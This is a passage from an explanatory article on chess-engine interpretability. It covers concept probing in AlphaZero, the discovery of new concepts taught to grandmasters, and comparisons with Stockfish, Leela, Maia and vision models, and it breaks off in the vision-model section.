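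### Human concepts inside the network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied the network without the search. They took their first concepts from Stockfish 8, an older version of one of the strongest chess programs. It judges a position by adding up scores for material (the value of the pieces on the board), mobility (how freely the pieces can move), king safety, threats and so on, and they treated each score as a concept. They also wrote formulas for 116 more concepts, such as whether a player is in check or still has both bishops.

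McGrath and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict each concept from the network's activity, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. AlphaZero's network has 20 layers, and each outputs 16,384 numbers. A probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. A penalty on the weights pushes most of them to zero, so the probe relies on a small part of the layer. They trained a separate probe for every concept at every layer, and repeated this for versions of the network from many stages of training.

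They tested the probes on 30,000 other positions. For numerical concepts, the score was r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For yes-or-no concepts, they rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scores 0 and 90 per cent accuracy scores 0.8.

A chess position already determines whether, for example, White can take Black's queen, so a network can't add that information, but it can rearrange it so that a weighted sum can extract it. McGrath and colleagues therefore compared their probes of AlphaZero with probes of the raw board and of an untrained network. Many concepts were hard to predict from either of these but became much easier to predict from AlphaZero's network as training went on.

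For many concepts, the scores stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. In a longer preprint of the study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report that from 64,000 steps onwards, probes could predict Stockfish's total score with an r² above 0.75, meaning that their squared errors were less than a quarter of those from always guessing the average. Probes could also tell whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead even without search.

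The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, compared games between different versions of AlphaZero before seeing the probe results. He thought the version from 16,000 training steps judged material crudely. That version lost all 100 games to the one from 32,000 steps. He thought the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety. His assessments roughly match the order in which Stockfish's concepts began to predict AlphaZero's evaluations, with material first and king safety, threats and mobility later.

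McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluations using only the difference in the number of each type of piece. After 128,000 steps, the best weights, averaged over three training runs, were close to the values beginners learn (1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen). This is perhaps the clearest case of AlphaZero arriving at a human concept, although piece values depend so heavily on the rules of chess that any strong player would probably need something similar.

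In an appendix to the preprint, McGrath and colleagues repeated the probing on a second training run and found "remarkable consistency" in how the concepts developed. This is good evidence that the runs converged on representations that let a probe read the same human concepts. The researchers compared how well the probes performed, not which parts of the network they relied on, so the result is not evidence that the two networks have matching features. The two runs also shared a network design and a training procedure.

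### What did not fit

Some concepts became harder to read from AlphaZero's network as it got stronger. Probes predicted Stockfish's threats score better at first and then worse. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score also became harder to read from the later layers.

AlphaZero probably did not outgrow human ideas about threats and material, even though Stockfish 8's scores for them became harder to read from the network. Those scores are only one attempt to turn what players know into a formula. Stockfish's material score includes adjustments that depend on the position, but a simpler measure, the difference in total piece value, became more readable with training and in deeper layers. Probes could also read specific threats, such as a possible capture of the queen, with high accuracy. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network may use some information in its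 middle layers and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

The largest errors in predicting Stockfish's total score also had an ordinary explanation. In 12 of the positions with these errors, the probe's prediction favoured White more than Stockfish's score did, and in all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's search follows a sequence of captures to its end before scoring the position, so its formula doesn't need to anticipate them, but AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to. The disagreement came from this difference in search rather than from unfamiliar chess knowledge.

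The probes never recovered a few concepts, such as the number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as their only bishop. Most of these concepts involved pawns, and the penalty on the probe's weights may explain why. The penalty limits a probe to a few numbers, and there are usually more pawns on the board than pieces of any other type, so the probe may miss much of what the network represents about them.

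McGrath and colleagues also looked for structure without starting from a list of concepts. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the network's activity on each square as a sum of a few recurring patterns, or factors. This gave 720 factors to interpret, 36 in each of the 20 layers. Some were easy to understand, such as one in the third layer that counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. But most factors in the later layers remained unexplained.

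These are the most promising places in the study to look for concepts that people lack, especially since most probe scores stopped improving by about the tenth layer. But an unexplained factor isn't necessarily an alien concept. McGrath and colleagues note that they may have chosen the wrong number of factors, or that a factor may make sense only in terms of factors from earlier layers. All 720 factors come from one network, so we can't tell whether a second training run would produce the same unexplained ones, which is the main question about convergence on unfamiliar concepts.

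### Four runs and one opening

Although the same concepts developed in both of the runs that McGrath and colleagues probed, different runs did not always prefer the same moves. Their main example is the Ruy Lopez, an old and important opening in which White's third move puts a bishop on b5, where it attacks a black knight. Black has two main replies, which many players now consider equally good. One is to bring out the other knight to f6 (the Berlin Defence, written 3...Nf6), and the other is to challenge the bishop by moving a pawn to a6 (3...a6). After a million training steps, the networks from four runs gave Black's replies these probabilities:

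| Training run | 3...Nf6 | 3...a6 | 3...Bc5 | All other moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% | 4.6% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% | 5.2% |

One way to measure how far apart two runs are is to add up the differences between their probabilities and halve the total:

d = ½ Σ |p(m) − q(m)|

Here p(m) and q(m) are the probabilities that the two runs give to move m. The distance is 0 if the runs agree completely and 1 if they have no move in common. For runs 1 and 2, the differences in the table are 87.3, 87.2, 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points. Half their sum is 87.4 points, so the distance is about 0.87. For runs 1 and 4 it is only about 0.03. Runs 2 and 3 are also close, at 0.04, while every other pair is at least 0.81 apart. (These figures treat all the remaining moves as one, so the true distances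 could be slightly larger.)

The runs therefore form two pairs with nearly opposite preferences. Averaging them would be misleading, because the average gives each main reply a probability of 45 to 49 per cent, and no run is close to that. ChessBase, a chess software company, concluded in an article about the study that there is no "unique" good chess player.

AlphaZero's training method may explain why each run strongly prefers one move over others that are about equally good. If the network happens to favour one reply early on, the search explores it more, and the network then trains on the search's choices, so a small accidental preference could grow. McGrath and colleagues found that the preference formed quickly and early in training, but they did not test what caused it. The result resembles the addition networks, where chance determined which of the equally good frequencies each network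 used.

This clear divergence in behaviour doesn't require different concepts. Two networks could represent king safety and mobility in the same way but weight them slightly differently. The difference wouldn't matter in most positions, but it could decide between two almost equally good moves. The two runs with such similar probe results may even prefer different replies to the Ruy Lopez. The preprint calls them seeds 3 and 1, so if the table lists the runs in numerical order, one prefers 3...Nf6 and the other 3...a6.

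As with move 37, agreement on a move would not show that two runs share concepts. In the three runs for which McGrath and colleagues plotted White's first move, AlphaZero came to favour advancing the queen's pawn two squares. They warn against reading much into this, because the training games were quick and included random noise. The percentages for the Ruy Lopez also need caution, because they describe the network's preferences before any search, and a search might change the move AlphaZero plays. McGrath and colleagues report many other cases of unstable preferences but describe only this one in detail, so it is hard to know how typical such a large split is.

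AlphaZero also developed its openings differently from people. In the earliest recorded games, nearly everyone began by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and other first moves became popular only gradually. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of first moves in bits, which can be converted to a number of equally likely moves. For people, that number rose from just over one before 1800 to between three and four by the end of the twentieth century. AlphaZero started with all 20 possible moves and narrowed them to about seven. The comparison is not quite fair, because the human record consists mostly of games by good players, while AlphaZero's includes the games it played as a beginner.

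### Other chess engines

Studies of other chess programs show whether these findings depend on AlphaZero's design. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) examined Stockfish 14.1, which can evaluate positions with either a hand-written formula or a small neural network. The network's piece values were again close to the conventional ones. However, the formula's concepts together explained less than half of the variation in the network's evaluations. By one measure, king safety as the formula defines it was less than a quarter as important to the network's evaluations as to the formula's.

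The network still took king safety into account. In the positions where the two evaluations disagreed most, Pálsson and Björnsson found that the formula often exaggerated the danger from an attacking rook or queen, while the network was more realistic. They concluded that the network had found a better way to evaluate king safety. This could be a superhuman concept, or just the ordinary concept with better judgement about when it matters. The network also detected threats, such as forks and mating attacks, that the formula could find only by searching. AlphaZero's network had a similar ability, so two quite different designs learned to anticipate moves.

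Leela Chess Zero is trained by self-play, like AlphaZero, but the version researchers have studied most is a transformer. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found that when it solves chess puzzles, it represents the move a player will make after the next one. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this finding to the seventh move of a sequence, counting both players' moves. Cruz replaced the network's activity for one square with activity from a slightly altered position and measured how much less likely the network became to choose the right move. The effect was often clear for squares where the player's later moves would end. The network also represented alternative sequences, much like what players call calculation.

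Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, asked which human concepts guide Leela's choice at each layer. They passed each middle layer's activity directly to the part of the network that chooses moves, which gave move probabilities for that layer. They then used these probabilities to calculate how much the layer's moves would change each of Stockfish 8's scores on average. Suppose a layer gives 70 per cent to a move that raises king safety by 20 points and 30 per cent to one that lowers it by 10. Its preference for king safety is then 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11 points.

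Leela's early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while its late layers increasingly favoured safe ones. Sandmann and colleagues found that this sometimes made the network miss winning moves that its earlier layers had found. When they altered the activity in a late layer to reduce the network's emphasis on limiting the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 such puzzles they had collected. This is stronger evidence than a probe can provide, because changing something defined by a human concept changed how the network played. Sandmann and colleagues still think Leela probably has features that do not correspond neatly to any of Stockfish's concepts.

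Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues reported a more pessimistic result in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025). They probed a transformer with 270 million parameters, which learned from Stockfish's evaluations instead of self-play, for six strategic concepts, including control of the centre. The probes were up to 85 per cent accurate in early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent accurate by layer 15; guessing would give 50 per cent. The researchers concluded that the deeper layers drift towards alien representations.

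The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Six familiar concepts became harder to read, but people might still be able to describe what replaced them. Deep layers may keep only what is needed to choose a move. Lomasov and colleagues also found that probes from ordinary chess were less accurate on Chess960, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random arrangement. Accuracy for well-placed knights fell from 83.6 to 72.4 per cent. The researchers attribute this to the network memorising familiar patterns, but the probes may have relied on patterns that are common only in ordinary chess.

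The engines seem to converge on piece values and on some ability to anticipate moves, but they differ from hand-written formulas on more complicated ideas such as king safety. But the engines are not fully independent. For example, Stockfish's developers recommend a training set that Leela generated, so some similarities between the two may come from that data. Several of these studies also used Stockfish's formulas to decide what to look for, so they would have missed any similarity that the formulas leave out.

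### The limits of probing

A probe can only test for a concept that somebody has already defined. A probe for king safety, for example, can show whether a network represents king safety as Stockfish defines it, but if it doesn't, the probe can't show what the network represents instead. Even probes for every term in every chess book would not show whether AlphaZero had learned anything else.

Other methods are less restricted. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), Litman switched off a single component of Maia-3, a small chess network, and found that it suppressed aimless knight moves. Players can easily understand this function, but a list of standard chess concepts would probably not include it.

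A probe can read information from a network that the network itself may not use. Cruz, for example, could read some information about the opponent's replies from Leela, but replacing the activity on the corresponding squares had no clear direct effect on Leela's choice of move. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may detect something that merely tends to accompany the concept. Separating the two by changing the position is hard because chess concepts depend on one another. If a queen shields its king from attack, for instance, moving the queen away also puts the king in check.

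In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), Pálsson and Björnsson compared how accurately probes detect a concept with how much that concept matters for play. They trained some versions of Stockfish's network without positions in which only one side had a pair of bishops, and others without positions in which only one side had a pair of knights. Probes detected the two concepts almost equally well in the normal network, but removing the bishop positions lowered playing strength by 21.7 Elo points, while removing the knight positions lowered it by only 10.0. Across six concepts, the correlation between a linear probe's accuracy and the loss of strength was 0.69, which could easily arise by chance with so few concepts.

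A linear probe can also score low on a concept that the network still encodes. Pálsson and Björnsson trained another network to compress a position into 32 numbers and then reconstruct it. The reconstruction was almost perfect, so the numbers must have encoded whether White had a queen. Yet as training continued, a linear probe became worse at detecting the queen from those numbers, while a more complex probe showed more accurately what they contained. This weakens the case for treating the fading concepts in AlphaZero, or in the deep layers of the network that Lomasov and colleagues studied, as signs of alien thinking.

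More complex probes have the opposite problem, since they may compute the concept themselves rather than find it in the network. One safeguard is to test whether a probe can learn an arbitrary pattern equally well. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) describes such a test for an AlphaZero network that plays Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. The researchers applied the same random rearrangement of cells to every board and trained a probe on the scrambled boards. They counted only how much better a probe did on the real concept than on this control as evidence that the network represented the concept.

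## New chess concepts taught to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues worked backwards from AlphaZero's decisions to find concepts for which nobody could train a probe. When AlphaZero chooses one line of play over another, its network's activity should differ between the two, and part of that difference might be a concept that nobody has named. They describe the method in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the journal version of their 2023 preprint.

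### From a decision to a vector

Schut and colleagues started by searching AlphaZero's games for positions where two strong versions of the network disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo rating points apart, so the stronger one should score about 61 per cent against the weaker. AlphaZero probably learned whatever decides these positions late in its training, so it is unlikely to be as basic as the value of a queen.

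In each position, Schut and colleagues compared the line AlphaZero's search chose with lines it had rated lower or visited less often. They excluded pairs the search rated about equally, because the choice between them could be arbitrary. Some rejected lines differed from the chosen one at the first move, and others a few moves later. Using several comparisons makes it less likely that the result depends on a peculiarity of one pair.

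They then looked for a vector v, a list of weights with one for each neuron in a layer, that gives the chosen line a higher score at every move. Let z⁺(t) be the layer's activity after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻(t, j) its activity after t moves of a line that departs at step j. The problem is

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j) for all t ≤ T and j ≤ T − 5

T is the length of the line, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Keeping this sum small pushes most of the weights to zero, which is how Schut and colleagues apply their requirement that a concept contain nothing irrelevant. If a plan aims to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Taken literally, these conditions would be satisfied by a vector of zeros, so a working version has to require the inequality to hold by some margin.

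Suppose a layer has three neurons and the margin is 1. Subtracting each neuron's activity in the rejected line from its activity in the chosen line gives 0, 2 and −3 after one move, and 1, 2 and 4 after two. Weights of 0, 0.5 and 0 give the chosen line a lead of exactly 1 both times, and every other set of weights that does so has a larger sum of absolute values. The vector gives weight only to the second neuron, the only one that is more active in the chosen line after both moves.

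Real layers are much larger. Layer 19, where Schut and colleagues found many of their concepts, has 16,384 neurons, and one position yields far fewer comparisons than that. With so many more neurons than comparisons, some vector will separate almost any two lines, whether or not a concept explains the choice. A vector could also track which side is winning, because the network usually rates the chosen line higher. A vector is therefore weak evidence of a concept until it passes further tests.

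### Which layers to search

To decide where to look, Schut and colleagues passed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through its network, and as many from grandmasters' games. For each layer they calculated the *rank* of the activity, which is the number of independent directions in which it varies:

| | Raw board | Layer 19 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters' games | 730 | 7,857 | 6,544 |
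| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 6,771 |
| Maximum possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 16,384 |

At layer 19 of AlphaZero's network, positions from AlphaZero's games span about 5 per cent more directions than positions from grandmasters' games, although they are no more varied on the raw board. Schut and colleagues take this as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack.

The evidence is fairly weak. AlphaZero's network learned from AlphaZero's games, so its training favored finer distinctions among positions of that kind. A network trained on human games might show the opposite pattern. The rank also doesn't measure whether the extra directions help anyone play better.

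### The teachability filter

Schut and colleagues next tested whether a weaker program could learn each candidate concept. They first collected *prototypes*, other positions where the same vector scores AlphaZero's chosen line above a rejected one at every move. For the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero, picking the latest one whose preferred move matched the teacher's on fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes, so that it could play chess but apparently had not learned the concept.

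The researchers trained the student to match the teacher's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the others. For comparison, they also trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, because learning from any of a stronger player's positions might help.

In the published examples, the student was a version of AlphaZero from 16,000 steps into training. It learned the concept's test positions faster from prototypes than from random positions. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought it to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play.

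Training the student on prototypes also improved its play in *random* positions more than training it on random positions did. This is odd if each set of prototypes teaches one particular idea. The prototypes may be good lessons in general, perhaps because the right move in them is harder to find.

This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates, a figure Schut and colleagues link to the rule for choosing the student. Some candidates may therefore have been removed because every earlier version already performed too well on them, not because a student failed to learn them.

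### The novelty filter

A teachable concept may still be one that people already know. To exclude these, Schut and colleagues broke down the activity from human games into a list of basic patterns, and did the same for AlphaZero's games. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector as a weighted sum of the first k patterns from each list. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

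novelty(v) = min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

Here the hᵢ are the patterns from human games, the aᵢ are those from AlphaZero's games, and each minimum is over the weights βᵢ or γᵢ. If the human patterns leave an error of 0.4 and AlphaZero's leave 0.3, the score is 0.1. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns left the smaller error at every value of k tested. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter, so only 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

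The novelty filter is not very hard to pass. The vectors come from positions in AlphaZero's games, so those games should usually describe them better than human games do. The score also depends on which positions people reach, which is not the same as what they know. A grandmaster may understand an idea well but rarely get the chance to use it.

### A bishop move that changes one pawn

One of the surviving concepts appears in a position where White wants to bring out a bishop. The grandmaster who saw this puzzle put the bishop on e3, a natural square where it helps control the centre. AlphaZero plays it to g5 (9.Bg5). Black can then chase it away by advancing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3.

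White has not lost time, because Black also used a move to push a pawn near its king forward one square. The position is otherwise the same as if the bishop had gone straight to e3.

That pawn matters a few moves later. In one of AlphaZero's lines, Black moves a knight to a square where a white pawn can take it, while a black bishop attacks White's queen. AlphaZero takes the knight rather than making the obvious move to save the queen. Black's bishop captures the queen, and White then captures the bishop. White has given up a queen, worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop, worth 6 together.

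AlphaZero's bishop move prepares a queen sacrifice that would otherwise fail, although Black does not have to allow it. After the sacrifice, White is better if Black's pawn is on h6, which leaves the king exposed, but is losing if the pawn is still on h7.

In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move, preparing to give up a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster called the queen move "useful" but thought the pawn advance was "not natural". Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, often by improving the placement of pieces. They admit it is not obvious exactly what the two puzzles have in common.

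They also calculated how the concept relates to ones that people have already named, and found links to Stockfish's measure of space and to the idea of recapturing a piece. These links show roughly which known ideas the concept is related to, but they do not really explain it. Still, the grandmaster's score on it rose from 0 to 2 out of 4, so people may be able to learn a superhuman concept from examples before anyone can describe it well.

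### The test with four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had already studied AlphaZero's play with McGrath and colleagues, so at least one of the four knew its style.

Each grandmaster first solved puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last stages at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

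| | Grandmaster 1 | Grandmaster 2 | Grandmaster 3 | Grandmaster 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before teaching | 0/12 | 4/12 | 3/12 | 6/16 |
| After teaching | 5/12 | 7/12 | 5/12 | 7/15 |
| Change in percentage points | +42 | +25 | +17 | +9 |

Schut and colleagues give the last change as 6 per cent, apparently because they divide the one extra solution by 16. Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) before the teaching and 24 of 51 (47 per cent) afterwards.

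Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 8 of the 10 changes would be rises about 5 per cent of the time, so this split could be luck.

Schut and colleagues report a stronger result, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. However, that standard error is too small for their counts of 8 rises, 3 ties, 2 falls and 11 extra solutions if each concept is one observation. Even the most uniform gains that fit those counts have a standard error of about 0.3, which puts the average gain less than three standard errors from zero instead of seven. This is still encouraging, but four players are too few to show much about grandmasters in general.

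### Learning or priming

The bigger problem is that the grandmasters had no control group, although the researchers did compare the student program with one trained on random positions. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and then taken the same final test. Without one, nobody can tell whether the grandmasters learned particular concepts or just what AlphaZero's answers tend to look like.

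Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the teaching may have primed the players to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves. They reply that top players routinely search for such moves, and so should be harder to prime than weaker players. This is plausible, but the puzzles came from positions on which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, and someone who had just seen a dozen of them might reasonably become suspicious of the natural move.

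Schut and colleagues mention that the puzzles varied in difficulty and that a player may have overthought some of them. Each grandmaster saw different concepts, so it is unclear whether those who did better were better learners or had easier concepts. They call the study a proof of concept and ask for a larger one.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* raises a different doubt, that AlphaZero may have calculated better than the grandmaster without having a concept the grandmaster lacked. Strong players often recognize an idea in a position but reject the move because they miss something several moves later. In the bishop puzzle, provoking a pawn move is a familiar idea, and the grandmaster may have missed the queen sacrifice.

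The grandmasters' scores on new puzzles improved after they saw a few worked examples. Unless priming caused the improvement, this counts against calculation as the whole explanation, because a few examples should not have helped much with calculation. Schut and colleagues suggest an intermediate explanation: people have fixed expectations about which ideas apply in which positions, while AlphaZero combines the same ideas more freely. This seems to fit their published examples best. If it is right, the new concepts are unusual combinations of familiar ones, and therefore superhuman at most rather than alien.

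### Putting an engine's reasons into words

As of December 2026, no one seems to have replicated the grandmaster experiment. Outsiders would find it hard to repeat exactly because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, although Schut and colleagues published the puzzles.

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) is the closest recent work with human judges, but its method does not look inside the engine. A language model proposes a chess idea as a short program that returns true or false for any position. The method keeps the idea if it holds more often in winning positions than in losing ones and does not overlap too much with earlier ideas. To explain a move, it selects ideas that tend to hold after that move but not after a weaker alternative.

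Press and Golubev then test these ideas on new positions. Some positions follow the good line at first but include a later mistake that throws away the advantage, so an idea that only describes how the board looks will fail. An idea's score is its accuracy on the group of positions where it does worst. The best of eight language models, Anthropic's Fable 5, averaged 3.1 per cent when asked for explanations directly and 29.6 per cent with the new method. Fifteen titled players preferred the new explanations in 59.9 per cent of 232 choices, but the margin of error includes 50 per cent.

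Even the best written ideas explain only part of why an engine's move is good, but the rest isn't necessarily alien. When Press and Golubev used the test answers to pick the best idea from any of the eight models, the average rose to 66 per cent, which suggests that a good part of the problem is choosing the right familiar idea.

Their test would also be useful for checking the vectors from AlphaZero. If a vector captures what makes the queen sacrifice work, it should distinguish the position with the pawn on h6 from the otherwise identical one with the pawn on h7.

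### What the study shows about convergence

Schut and colleagues studied only AlphaZero, and every step of their method relied on it. So even if the grandmasters learned new concepts, a second AlphaZero might never have found them.

The student was an earlier version of the teacher, with the same design and starting point, and further training had already turned it into a network that had learned the concept. Its success therefore shows little about whether an unrelated network could learn the concept. Language models that share a starting point can even pass on traits through apparently unrelated data, an effect known as subliminal learning.

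The novelty scores have a similar limitation, because the researchers passed the human games through AlphaZero's network as well. Another engine might represent the same games differently and give different scores. The researchers also marked the puzzles according to AlphaZero's choices. Different training runs can favor opposite replies to the same opening, so another run might have counted some of the grandmasters' "wrong" answers as right. The researchers left out lines of nearly equal value, which should have reduced this problem but probably did not remove it.

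The grandmasters provide somewhat better evidence. They share neither AlphaZero's design nor its training, so if they learned a concept, it cannot depend entirely on the details of AlphaZero's network. But learning an idea from worked examples is much easier than discovering it. Generations of strong players had not put these ideas into regular use, and another network might also miss them.

The teachability stage kept only concepts that a weaker AlphaZero could learn from a few examples, so the study also reveals little about the 97.6 per cent of candidates that this stage removed. Many of these were probably noise or things that every version had learned. Others may have been real concepts that are too complicated to teach this way, and nobody knows whether other networks have them.

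Some alien concepts could also have passed, because the student was a program. The five concepts on which the grandmasters did not improve might be examples, but with about four puzzles before the teaching and four after, they might equally be ordinary concepts tested with hard puzzles.

### Looking for plans in Leela

The nearest work on a second system is Poupart's *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024), which studied Leela Chess Zero, the open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Poupart took 200,000 positions from games between computers and generated better and worse lines of play from each. He then trained a sparse autoencoder to represent Leela's activity using a dictionary of 2,048 features. The training encouraged some features to represent what the better and worse lines had in common and the others to represent how they differed.

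If the second group of features captured Leela's plans, a linear probe should be able to use them to tell whether a position came from a better or a worse line. The probe did only slightly better than guessing. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, was 0.57 with the second group and 0.58 with all the features. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if the two kinds of line were equally common.

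Poupart hand-picked two features to illustrate the results. One seemed to be about protecting pieces and the other about threats from a rook, both familiar to any player. Some other features responded mainly to a single square or a single line of play.

These results fit the suspicion that a vector can separate good from bad lines in one position without working in others. But they are not a fair test of the AlphaZero concepts. Poupart generated the lines from the network's direct outputs instead of a full search, so the good lines may not have been much better than the bad ones. Poupart also used no filter like those that removed more than 98 per cent of AlphaZero's candidate concepts.

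Poupart also compared features across four versions of a ten-layer Leela network, rated from 1,893 to 4,238. Features in earlier layers seemed more universal. But the four versions were stages in the training of one network, so the comparison shows which features persist during training, not which ones separate runs share. Poupart left designing a common dictionary for several networks to future work, and did not look for AlphaZero's concepts in Leela.

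Lomasov and colleagues used sparse vectors much like those of Schut and colleagues on a chess transformer, which has a different design from AlphaZero's network. They did so only for six concepts that people had already labelled. The method therefore does not depend on AlphaZero's design, but nobody seems to have used it to look for one engine's unfamiliar concepts in another.

### The missing experiment

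Such an experiment would not need any new techniques. One version could go as follows:

1. Train several AlphaZero-style networks from different seeds until they are about equally strong. Extract candidate vectors from one of them, run A, and do not filter them yet.
2. For each candidate, save the prototypes as sequences of positions, with both the chosen and the rejected lines. The vector itself is useless in another network, but any chess network can process the same positions.
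3. Feed half of these lines to run B and find the sparsest vector that scores the chosen lines higher. Then count how often it also does so on the other half.
4. Change run B's activity along the new vector and check whether its choice of move changes accordingly. This would show whether run B uses the concept or merely contains the information.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with engines of other designs.

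Leela would be a good choice for the last step. The version Cruz studied is a 15-layer transformer with about 109 million parameters, which processes each square of the board much as a language model processes a word. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) gives researchers more tools for breaking such a network's activity into features.

Maia-2, a network that learned from human games, could be used to check whether a concept is new to humans. If Maia-2 also has the concept, it is probably not new. *Playing Dumb* (2026) has already trained sparse autoencoders on Maia-2, with 16,384 features for each of its two main blocks.

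The comparison would need at least two baselines. The first is the same test on unrelated pairs of lines with the same difference in value. Every strong engine represents who is winning, and the chosen lines are mostly the winning ones, so a vector could succeed in run B by capturing only who is winning. The second is a repeat of the extraction within run A, because the method may not find the same thing twice even in one network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), two autoencoders trained on the same language model from different seeds shared only 30 per cent of their features.

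Suppose a repeated extraction in run A gets 80 per cent of the held-out lines right, run B gets 75 per cent, and the unrelated lines give 60 per cent. Interpreting run B's score requires the other two figures as baselines, and they show that it recovers 15 of the 20 points specific to the concept, or three-quarters.

The results would have different explanations depending on where a concept appeared:

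| Where the concept appears | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Run A only | Chance in training |
| Several AlphaZero runs, but not Leela | Their common design |
| Several AlphaZero runs and Leela, but not Maia-2 | Convergence on something that human play lacks |
| All of them, including Maia-2 | People's games already contain it |

A concept with no match in run B might still be there, stored in a form that no linear vector can read. Maia-2 is a weaker player, so it might lack a concept that some grandmasters know. Success in step 3 would not show that run B had singled out the concept independently. To test that, researchers would have to run the whole extraction separately in run B and check whether any of the resulting vectors picked out the same positions.

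Applying the teachability filter only after these comparisons would let researchers compare the candidates that pass with those that fail. If the unteachable candidates recurred across runs as often as the teachable ones, networks would be converging on concepts that are hard to teach even to another program.

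## Vision models: are the shared features the ones people can read?

Nobody has run that comparison on chess engines, but researchers have run a similar one on image models, with many more networks. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) broke the representations of 162 models into features, measured how closely each feature recurred in the other models, and asked people what the features seemed to represent.

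### From photographs to dimensions

Of the 162 models, 99 are convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, and 51 are transformers. Some learned from labelled pictures, others from pictures alone or pictures with captions. Mahner and colleagues fed every model the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and recorded the activity of the last layer before the output.

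From this activity they calculated how similar each model makes any two photographs, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then looked for 50 *dimensions* that would reproduce these similarities. A dimension gives every photograph a loading of zero or more, and the similarity of photographs i and j is roughly

s(i, j) ≈ w₁(i) w₁(j) + w₂(i) w₂(j) + … + w₅₀(i) w₅₀(j)

Here wₖ(i) is the loading of photograph i on dimension k. If two photographs each have a loading of 0.6 on a dimension for animals and 0.5 on one for green backgrounds, and share no other dimension, their similarity is about 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61.

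Each dimension is a feature, though it comes from the model's similarities between photographs and not directly from its neurons. Models are easier to compare this way because every dimension is a list of loadings for the same photographs.

### Scoring how well a dimension recurs

Suppose two models each have two dimensions, with these invented loadings for four photographs:

| | Dog | Cat | Apple | Lorry |
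|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, dimension 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Model A, dimension 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Model B, dimension 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B, dimension 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

Mahner and colleagues measure the agreement between two lists a and b by the squared cosine of the angle between them:

cos²(a, b) = (Σ aᵢbᵢ)² / (Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

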